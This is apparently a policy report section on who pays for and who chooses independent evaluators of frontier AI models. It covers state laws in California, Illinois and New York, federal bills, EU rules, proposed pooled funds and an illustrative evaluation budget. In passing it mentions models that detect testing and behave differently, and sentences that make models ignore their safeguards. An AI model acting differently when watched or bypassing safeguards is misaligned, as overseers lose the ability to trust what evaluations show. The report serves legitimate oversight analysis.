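Assessment is also voluntary, as the act explicitly doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO in order to develop or sell an AI model. The main incentive it offers is that if someone sues over harm from an AI system, evidence that the system passed through an audit under a recognised standard counts as relevant, though it doesn't settle the case. Suppose an audit costs $1 million and raises a developer's chance of winning a $100 million lawsuit from 50% to 55%. That is worth $5 million if the lawsuit happens, so the audit pays for itself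 only if the developer thinks a lawsuit is at least 20% likely.

An early version of the bill offered approved companies a legal defence against injury claims. This would have brought evaluators many more customers, but because companies could choose their evaluator, it would also have given them a strong reason to look for a lenient one. A weaker incentive to be evaluated is probably better while nobody knows how good the evaluators are.

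The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell a covered AI audit in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as a check on the controls a company needs to comply with state law. That definition would not obviously include an experiment on whether a model helps novices make a weapon.

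Auditors pay an annual fee, which can be spent only on running the scheme. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees alone covered this, each auditor would pay $100,000 to $200,000 with 50 registered, or $5,000 to $10,000 with 1,000. The higher fees would hurt a small non-profit far more than a big accounting firm. A large register is possible because the law covers far more than frontier models, and the estimate also allowed for general taxes to cover some of the cost.

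The legislature relaxed one of the independence rules. The earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only during the audit. This makes it easier to recruit auditors in a small field, but an auditor who hopes to work for the company soon afterward may hold back criticism.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405. Its witness, Laura Bennett, called the bill premature because AI auditing lacks objective standards, and warned that a register without them would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal's summary of the hearing. Her worry is reasonable, since SOC 2 has published criteria and still has a problem with copied reports. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, agrees that auditing works best against a defined standard,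 but told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step towards a system with more required audits. The timetable supports Bogen's case a little, because the state must publish its criteria for IVOs a year before the register becomes compulsory. OpenAI also welcomed the laws, but said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments.

### Illinois: a compulsory audit that the developer buys

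Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

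The Illinois law requires the auditor to be free of financial conflicts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The law also gives the auditor access to all the material it needs (DLA Piper, 2026), which is an important improvement on voluntary arrangements. METR had no such right at OpenAI, where company staff selected the first batch of records.

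The auditor examines only whether the developer has complied with the act and whether its internal controls work. The act requires the developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, so companies are largely audited against "their own standards", as *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, puts it. A developer that sets a very high threshold for calling a model dangerous could pass easily, much as Windows 2000 earned its certificate on the assumption that none of its users were hostile. But an audit could catch a company that promised tests and never ran them.

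Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy and send both to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. This is more than most SOC 2 customers can show the public, though how much more will depend on the redactions.

There may also be too few independent people who can do the work. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. If a dozen developers each needed a review of that size every year, the work would take roughly seven full-time staff. That many qualified people are not hard to find, but it is harder to find seven who have never worked for the companies, hold no shares in them and don't hope to join them, particularly since the companies pay so well.

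### New York's charge on large developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must register with a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, publish a safety framework, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes a charge on large developers to fund the programme's administration.

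The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the department to charge large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for the cost of administering the act. A developer that hasn't paid its share may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

Pro rata means in proportion, but the act doesn't specify in proportion to what. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and four developers have revenues of $400 billion, $60 billion, $39 billion and $1 billion. An equal split would charge each developer $2.5 million. A split by revenue would charge the largest $8 million and the smallest $20,000. Splitting by revenue is fairer to the smallest company, but most of the largest company's revenue might come from advertising or cloud storage. The department could instead base each share on the number of models a developer has or the computing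 power used to train them, which are more closely related to the cost of oversight.

The formula will probably come in a regulation. According to Dodd Frank Update, the same department began licensing virtual-currency firms in 2015 without a rule for charging them the cost of supervision, and added one later.

The office may use the money to cover its direct and indirect costs of administering the act. It has to receive incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, keep a public list of registered developers and, from 2028, write an annual report. Reviewing whether a developer's framework meets the law would also count as administering the act. The act does not mention buying tests of models, and a developer charged for a programme of laboratory experiments would have a reasonable argument that the state had exceeded its powers. The act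 requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators and how far those evaluators were involved with each new model, but a developer could apparently comply by reporting that it used none.

The law exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less, which addresses the common objection that such charges burden small companies. Even a $1 million charge would be only 0.2% of revenue for a company just above that threshold. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product could train a very capable model and owe nothing, though it would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about its models when it released them.

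### The state testing centre at Binghamton

New York has paid for testing separately. In November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which is public. The center will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the oversight office review developers' frameworks, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) says its researchers will study whether systems "can be manipulated" or can compromise privacy, among other questions.

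Donors led by Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate, gave $30 million to a new AI safety research center in New York, and the state contributed $25 million, according to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026). Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State* reports that more than 80 researchers will take part, using the state's Empire AI computing system.

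At AVERI's budgeted rate of about $460,000 per staff member a year, 80 full-time researchers would use up $55 million in about eighteen months. The university presumably pays many of them already, so the money should last much longer, but it is a start-up fund, not a regular income. The charge on developers could provide regular income if the oversight office paid the centre to review frameworks.

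A public university does not need repeat business from AI companies. Spangler (2026), in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, reports that the centre will also train safety experts, which may increase the supply of evaluators more than any register would. The centre's weakness is access to unreleased models, which the RAISE Act does not oblige developers to hand over. It will have to test models already on sale or negotiate for access to the others, as the British institute does.

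### Bills in Congress

According to DLA Piper, a bipartisan federal draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would add a compulsory audit to a version of California's scheme. The federal government would license and oversee independent verification organizations (IVOs), and large developers would have to hire them. This resembles the payment card system's approved list of assessors. Virginia has told its officials to study whether an IVO scheme would work there.

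The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, came out of that draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Its original version included independent audits and heavier duties for larger developers, and would have set one national standard to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

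By December, three rival proposals had been made, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, giving developers the same reason to produce evidence as American drug makers have had since 1962. The SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would not need an invitation or depend on the companies for future contracts.

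Either taxes or fees can fund a regulator that approves or inspects products. The FDA approved drugs for thirty years on taxpayers' money before it began charging fees. If taxes funded an AI regulator, its budget would depend on Congress every year, as NHTSA's has. Fees would bring in more money as the industry grew, but if Congress copied the FDA's drug fee programme, developers would also get to negotiate every five years over how the regulator spent the money. A charge written into permanent law would better protect the regulator from that influence.

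A different worry about government evaluators is that politicians might decide what they test or what happens to the results. In August 2026 the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticized a White House framework for evaluating frontier models because the government would not reveal its criteria, its evaluators or the companies taking part. Some secrecy is justified, since publishing test questions about biological weapons would help both attackers and developers who wanted to train their models for the test. Hiding who the evaluators are or who pays them is much harder to justify.

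### A clearinghouse that would assign the auditors

In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposed a way to stop developers choosing their own auditors. A federal clearinghouse would:

- accredit AI auditors against minimum standards
- collect fees from developers that opted in
- use the money to support auditors, including new firms
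- assign auditors to developers.

The proposal is partly a response to political control of agencies. It cites the Supreme Court cases *Loper Bright*, which ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. It argues that agencies will now find it harder to judge technical questions neutrally, so private auditors should do the testing under federal oversight.

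Using accredited auditors reduces politicians' influence over test results, but only a little. An administration that controls accreditation can revoke the accreditation of an auditor whose findings it dislikes, or make sure that friendly firms qualify. Congress could reduce this risk by publishing the accreditation criteria and letting rejected auditors appeal to a court.

Neutral assignment of auditors is the strongest part of the plan, and it was one of the package of changes that made Gujarat's auditors more truthful. But Gujarat had 34 audit firms that could all measure chimney smoke. If only three organisations can competently test whether a model helps someone make a biological virus, a lottery would do little more than rotate the work among them, and a developer would soon know all three. The clearinghouse would also have to match auditors to subjects, since an expert in hacking may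 know nothing about virology. The plan's proposal to fund new firms is a sensible response, though training specialists will take years.

A bigger problem is that developers could refuse to take part, and those with the most to fear from a test probably would. The clearinghouse could test models already on sale without the developer's consent, as Euro NCAP can with cars, but it would need consent to test unreleased ones. It would work better alongside a law like Illinois's, which already makes developers pay for an audit and would only have to be changed so that they no longer choose the auditor.

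### A pooled fund paid for by developers

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed a similar idea without the federal agency in a 2025 article for Tech Policy Press. Developers would pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the first members together and could provide the initial money, but an independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

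Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The top companies were then spending between $19 billion and $100 billion a year, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. They compare this to what large American companies pay for their financial audits.

Capital spending is an attractive base for contributions because it grows with the industry and, unlike profit, doesn't disappear when a company loses money. But a developer that builds its own data centres has high capital spending, while one that rents the same computing power from a cloud company records most of the cost as an operating expense. The second developer would pay much less for an equally capable model unless the fund also counted rent.

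Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating assessors so that none works with one company for too long, giving assessors a protected way to report interference, and sanctioning companies that retaliate. These measures would help protect against capture, but the obvious way to retaliate against a voluntary fund is to stop contributing, and it isn't clear what sanction could prevent that. The Health Effects Institute also relies on voluntary industry money, but the EPA's share of the funding gives carmakers a reason to stay involved. A fund paid for by AI developers alone would have no government partner to give them that reason. Making contributions compulsory would solve this problem but would require a law.

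The pooled fund and the clearinghouse are both mainly about who tests the model. Under either, the developer could still redact an excellent assessor's findings, so the rules on redaction would need as much attention as the lottery.

### Europe: hired evaluators and a regulator with its own powers

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate models that could cause harm on a very large scale. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a recognised way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused.

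Under the code's safety chapter, a developer must have qualified independent evaluators test such a model in addition to its own staff. There are two exceptions:

- The developer can show that the model is as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.
- The developer looked for a qualified evaluator early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and could not find one.

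The developer appoints the evaluators, so this is an auditee-pays arrangement unless a non-profit such as METR does the work without a fee. The second exception responds to a real shortage of evaluators, but it also gives developers some reason to offer low pay or unattractive terms. The code also requires developers to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access after release. This brings the in-kind support that METR now negotiates case by case closer to an obligation.

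The European Commission's AI Office can demand access to a model and test it, or appoint independent experts to do so, instead of relying on evaluators the developer hired. It can do this if the developer's documents are not enough to show whether the developer is complying, or if the office is investigating a serious risk. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses access. The British and American institutes have no comparable power.

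European taxpayers pay for this work. The AI Office's 2025 contracts covered subjects including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The contractors answer to the Commission, not to the company whose model they examine. A scientific panel of 60 experts advises the office and can formally alert it to a dangerous model, which can lead to an evaluation. Panel members cannot have ties to AI developers that would compromise their independence.

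The panel partly addresses the problem of political control because it can put on record warnings that officials would rather not receive. The Commission still decides whether to act on them. It could face pressure not to, because it also negotiates trade with the United States, whose government has repeatedly attacked European rules on American technology companies.

### The fee on large online platforms

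The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, does not charge model developers for their supervision. Under the EU's earlier Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU pay the Commission's costs of supervising them, which came to about €45 million for the first year.

1. The Commission estimates what supervision will cost in the coming year.
2. It divides the total among the services according to their average number of monthly users in the EU.
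3. It caps each company's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide profit in the previous year. A company that made €10 billion therefore pays at most €5 million, and one that made a loss pays nothing.
4. The other companies cover what the capped ones don't pay.

Meta and TikTok's owner challenged their fees. Meta complained that profitable companies were paying for loss-making ones that might need just as much supervision. On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that had set the two companies' fees, on procedural grounds. It held that the Commission's method of counting users was so central to the fee that it belonged in a general regulation, known as a delegated act, rather than in the individual decisions. The court left the fees in force temporarily so that the Commission could correct the procedure, and it did not rule out charging platforms for supervision.

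New York's department should take note, because its statute leaves even more of the formula open. A charge is an unreliable way to fund a testing programme if a court can annul it because officials settled the details in the wrong document, especially when the companies paying it can afford excellent lawyers to challenge it.

The European formula would also work poorly for AI developers. A frontier developer can lose billions of dollars a year while it trains its most dangerous models, and the profit cap would then reduce its fee to zero. The number of users is a poor measure of risk, because some of the worst risks come from models that a developer uses only internally. The pooled-fund proposal also uses a rate of 0.05%, but applies it to capital spending instead of profit. A developer with $20 billion of capital spending and a $5 billion loss would owe the fund $10 million, but would owe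 nothing under the European cap.

The Digital Services Act requires the platforms to hire independent auditors every year at their own expense, in addition to paying the fee that funds the supervisor. Illinois has a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers pay a pro rata share of the state's costs and also pay for their own audit.

### Who would pay, who would choose and what is compulsory

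| | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | What is compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Whoever wants an assessment, usually the developer | The developer, from a state-approved list | Nothing for developers |
| Illinois's audit | The developer | The developer | A yearly audit from 2028, with a redacted report |
| New York's oversight office | Large developers, in shares not yet defined | No evaluator; the office reviews reports and frameworks | Registration, payment and reporting |
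| Binghamton centre | Donors and state taxpayers | The centre does the testing | Nothing; access to unreleased models is by agreement |
| Proposed clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse | Nothing until a developer opts in |
| Proposed pooled fund | Developers, at 0.05% of AI capital spending | The fund | Nothing |
| EU code of practice | Usually the developer | The developer | Outside evaluation for signatories, with two exceptions |
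| EU AI Office | European taxpayers | The AI Office | Access to the model when the office demands it |

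## What a programme of AI evaluation would cost and who could pay

Independent evaluation of six frontier AI developers might cost between $49 million and $256 million a year. These totals come from an illustrative calculation, not a published estimate, and they depend heavily on its assumptions. But even the high total is less than Anthropic earned every two days, on average, in the third quarter of 2026, so the industry can afford it. Dividing the cost is harder, and several of the worst obstacles have little to do with money.

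### An illustrative budget

The two cases rest on these assumptions:

- Each member of staff costs $460,000 a year including overheads, which is AVERI's budgeted rate.
- Each developer releases three major models a year in the low case and six in the high case, making 18 or 36 releases.
- A test uses $200,000 of computing, enough for 100 tasks with eight long attempts at each. Every release gets five tests and one staff-year of work in the low case, or 15 tests and three staff-years in the high case. The staff time has to cover updating the tests as well as running them.
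- Evaluators back-check one of the developer's own results per release, or two in the high case. The system cards in *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* contained about five internal evaluations each, so one per release matches the 20% rate in Gujarat. Each back-check takes $200,000 of computing and three months of one person's time.
- The low case has one human trial, with 150 participants at $10,000 each. The high case has two, with 300 participants each at $20,000 a head.
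- Two evaluators work full time inside each developer, or six in the high case. Six is the number of METR employees now working at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).
- Ten people stand ready to investigate incidents and carry out two inquiries a year, each using $400,000 of computing, as METR's did at OpenAI. In the high case, 25 people carry out six inquiries, each using $1 million.
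- A secure site for handling confidential material costs $5 million a year. The high case has three sites at $10 million each. These figures are guesses.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Tests at each release | $26.3 million | $157.7 million |
| Back-checks of developers' results | $5.7 million | $22.7 million |
| Human trials | $1.5 million | $12.0 million |
| Evaluators inside developers | $5.5 million | $16.6 million |
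| Incident inquiries | $5.4 million | $17.5 million |
| Secure facilities | $5.0 million | $30.0 million |
| **Total** | **about $49 million** | **about $256 million** |

Computing makes up about half of each total, assuming evaluators pay list prices. If the law required developers to supply it free, the cash needed would fall to about $27 million or $128 million.

The low total is probably too low. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that Britain's AISI assessed 30 models in two years, an average of 15 a year, compared with 18 a year in the low case. AISI's budget of about £66 million a year is larger than the low total, although it also covers research and grants.

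Even the high total may be too low. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic's share alone would average at least $200 million a year, or nearly four-fifths of the high total for all six developers. The sums aren't quite comparable, because building capacity could include training staff and developing tools that Accenture then uses for other clients.

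### What the developers earn and spend

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the three months to September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). It must pay $69.8 billion under its computing and infrastructure agreements by the end of September 2027 (MarketWatch, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026).

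OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year in August, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). In 2025 it took in $13 billion and spent $34 billion (Stan, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, 2026).

The table shows the budget for all six developers as a share of what one of them earns or spends:

| | Amount | Low budget | High budget |
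|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate | $68 billion a year | 0.07% | 0.38% |
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure, at its first-half rate | $17.9 billion a year | 0.28% | 1.4% |
| Anthropic's computing payments due in the year to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | 0.07% | 0.37% |
| OpenAI's revenue, at its August rate | $40 billion a year | 0.12% | 0.64% |
| OpenAI's total spending in 2025 | $34 billion | 0.15% | 0.75% |

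A cost of $256 million a year, spread over six companies, would have added little to the losses that developers could cite as a reason not to pay. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, mostly because it bought expensive computing at short notice and matched its employees' charitable donations.

*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, though it said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government funding, neither of which exists yet. Accenture is also the biggest user of Anthropic's coding tool, which gives it a second business reason to stay on good terms with the company it will evaluate. If Anthropic put the same $200 million a year into a fund it didn't control, the evaluations would cost it no more and outsiders would have much better reason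 to believe them.

### Splitting the bill

Under a pro rata levy, each developer pays the budget multiplied by its share of a chosen base, such as revenue. The choice of base matters more to most of these developers than the size of the budget.

Suppose the budget is $150 million, roughly midway between the two totals, and there are six hypothetical developers. Together they have $600 billion of revenue and make 25 releases a year, so the flat fee is $6 million per release. Training compute is the amount of calculation a developer uses to train its models.

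| | Revenue | Share of training compute | Releases | Charge by revenue | Charge by compute | Charge by release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising giant | $300 billion | 25% | 6 | $75 million | $37.5 million | $36 million |
| Social media company | $180 billion | 10% | 2 | $45 million | $15 million | $12 million |
| Largest AI lab | $60 billion | 30% | 6 | $15 million | $45 million | $36 million |
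| Second AI lab | $40 billion | 20% | 4 | $10 million | $30 million | $24 million |
| Smaller AI company | $18 billion | 10% | 4 | $4.5 million | $15 million | $24 million |
| Start-up | $2 billion | 5% | 3 | $0.5 million | $7.5 million | $18 million |

A charge on revenue costs the advertising and social media companies most, and a charge on compute costs the two big labs most. The flat fee is worst for the two smallest companies. It takes 0.9% of the start-up's revenue but 0.012% of the advertising company's.

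Revenue is the easiest basis for a charge to check because listed companies publish audited accounts. Counting only revenue from AI would be fairer, but officials would have to decide how much of a search engine's advertising income comes from the AI answers on the page. Revenue also changes quickly. Anthropic's grew twelvefold in a year, so a charge based on the previous year's revenue would greatly understate its size. Using the latest quarter would mostly solve this. Profit would be a much worse basis, since Anthropic has made an operating profit in only one of its past seven quarters.

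Training compute is a better guide to what a model can do, and a charge based on it would also reach start-ups with no revenue. But developers don't generally publish it, so an official would need to inspect their records. Developers could also reduce the charge by training less and letting the finished model work longer on each problem. Planned spending on computing would be an even less reliable base. OpenAI told investors in February that its computing bill would be around $600 billion and in July that it would be $856 billion (Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

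A flat fee per release is simple and charges developers for the work they cause, but a developer can avoid it by releasing fewer models and using the others only internally.

A combination of release fees and an annual charge, like the FDA's, would probably work best. Release tests and back-checks make up about two-thirds of the budget, and a fee of $1.8 million to $5 million per release would cover their direct cost. The annual charge could pay for the rest. It could initially be based on AI revenue, plus a minimum payment for any developer above a set amount of training compute, and then be based entirely on compute once developers have to report it.

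### Release tests: fees paid into a pool

Tests before a release are predictable and similar for every developer, so fees are a suitable way to fund them. The developer would pay a fee into the pool regardless of the result, as with an FDA application fee, and the pool's managers would choose the evaluator and pay it from the pool.

Pooled funding fails if the developer controls the timetable. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators' access before release ranges from none to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One staff-year of work would take about 12 people to finish in 20 working days, or about 46 people in five. Few evaluators could supply 46 people at short notice, even if the pool could pay them.

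New tests are also needed continually, and fees for running tests may not cover the cost of making them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* models this problem. A question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the limit of what the best models can do. As models improve, easier questions stop distinguishing between them, and writing harder ones requires scarcer experts, so the cost of each replacement rises at an accelerating rate. Private producers also spend too little. If doubling a test's value takes four times the spending, a producer that captures only a fifth of the value to society will spend a twenty-fifth of the ideal amount. The pool should therefore pay directly for tests to be written rather than expect to buy them ready-made.

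### Questions that span developers: public trials

No single developer has much reason to find out whether AI models in general help novices make a biological weapon, or how chatbots affect lonely teenagers. Taxpayers could fund trials to answer these questions, as they funded ALLHAT and RECOVERY. One government could afford the $1.5 million to $12 million in the budget.

Larger trials can detect smaller effects. Suppose 10% of people succeed at a laboratory task using only the internet. If an AI model raises the success rate to about 27%, a trial of 150 people, half of them given the model, has an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A trial of 300 would have the same chance of detecting a rise to about 22%. A smaller increase could still be disastrous if millions of people had access to the model, and a trial on this scale would probably miss it.

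Trials also fail if models change faster than researchers can study them. If recruitment, eight weeks of laboratory work and analysis take nine months in all, the published result may concern a model the developer has already replaced twice. A standing trial could reduce this problem by recruiting continuously and giving new participants the latest model, so that organisers wouldn't have to find a laboratory and write a protocol each time. Each developer would still have to keep one version of its model available until each round ended.

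### Facts only the developer has: mandated studies

Some evidence exists only inside the company. For example, METR could not examine how the behaviour of OpenAI's agents had arisen in training, and outsiders can't count how often a developer's own monitors catch its models breaking rules. A regulator could order the developer to study such questions at its own expense, as the FDA does after a drug goes on sale. Back-checks would then show whether the developer had reported truthfully.

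A mandate to conduct a study fails when ignoring it costs less than complying. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for skipping its first audit, an amount Anthropic earns in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. A stronger incentive, as with drugs, would be to withhold permission to release a developer's next model until the developer has completed the study of its last one.

Mandated studies also depend on the regulator knowing which studies to order. This is a strong argument for placing evaluators inside AI developers, where they are more likely to notice a worrying pattern that no outsider would have thought to investigate.

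### Hidden flaws: prizes

Prizes suit flaws that are hard to find but easy to verify, such as a sentence that reliably makes a model ignore its safeguards, which organisers can test in a minute. Organisers could also plant faults in a model and pay people to find them, as DARPA did with software. Prizes would add little to the budget. Repeating the $171,800 Gray Swan contest for every release would cost about $3 million to $6 million a year in prize money.

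Prizes fail when entries are expensive to check. The organisers can easily see that a model has answered a question about making a toxin, but testing whether the instructions work requires a laboratory and would be dangerous. Prizes also fail if a criminal will pay more for the flaw than the organisers will, or if AI-written entries swamp the people checking them, as happened to curl.

### Seeing models before release

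An evaluator with funding still has no right to access a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even early access to a finished model comes too late. Tests of the final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face example supports the argument.

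Anthropic now gives METR's team company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared this to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Paying METR from a levy would not remove this important difference from a bank supervisor, because only a law could give METR authority that Anthropic cannot revoke.

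*Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance. The first is about the best that anyone achieves today. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet technically possible, so a fund could pay for research towards them but could not buy an audit at either level.

### Results that go out of date

A crash rating stays roughly accurate for as long as the maker builds the same car. But *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an AI audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. It proposes that each finding state the conditions it depends on and expire automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, at regular intervals and monitor the rest automatically.

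This would make the budget harder to control. A developer that changes its model every week could trigger far more than 36 reviews a year, and the pool would need a rule for which changes are big enough to require a review.

### Keeping secrets

Giving evaluators more access to a model produces better evidence but also creates more ways for its developer to lose secrets. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks, including theft of the model, accidental exposure and stolen passwords. These risks are real, though Google supported the project and has an obvious interest in the subject. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each word may be able to work out details of its design.

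Secrecy also conflicts with the best idea from Gujarat, which is to assign evaluators by lottery. Evaluators who move from one developer to another will take what they have learned with them, even if they never copy a file. The pool could keep a separate team for each developer, but then it would need more people and would lose some of the benefit of rotation.

Giving the full report to a regulator and the redacted one to the public would partly address redactions like the ones METR accepted at Anthropic. *The Benchmark Ceiling* recommends keeping test questions secret while publishing how experts write and score them. That would let outsiders judge the method without helping developers train their models for the test.

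### Developers abroad and open weights

A country can charge a foreign developer a fee as a condition of selling access to its model there. It has much less power over a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, for anyone to download. Such a developer may have no local revenue to tax and no reason to respond to the country's regulators.

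Open weights solve the problem of access, because anyone can run the model, look inside it and repeat someone else's test. But evaluators usually get the model when everyone else does, and if they find a problem, the copies people have already downloaded can't be recalled. Users can also remove the safeguards, so testing the model as published would understate the danger.

If only developers that keep their weights private paid into the pool, they would be funding tests of a competitor that gives its product away, and they might welcome an alarming result. Taxpayers are a better source of money for testing open-weight models.

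### People the developers also want

The programme would need about 45 full-time staff in the low case and 187 in the high case. A levy could fund salaries that match a developer's, but not the shares a developer gives its staff. MarketWatch reports that Anthropic sought a valuation of at least $1.5 trillion for its public offering. At that valuation, an employee who owned 0.001% of the company would have shares worth $15 million, more than the budget allows for one member of staff over 30 years.

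Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. The rule is sensible, but many of the people who know most about frontier models would have to give up a fortune to qualify. Higher pay would help the pool recruit from other evaluators but would not increase the total number of evaluators. Training new people would, but developers could then hire them too.

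More staff would not settle every question either. METR reported that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has also argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. A programme might therefore do better to start near the low total and grow as it finds capable evaluators, because spending $256 million in the first year would probably mean hiring people who could not do the job.
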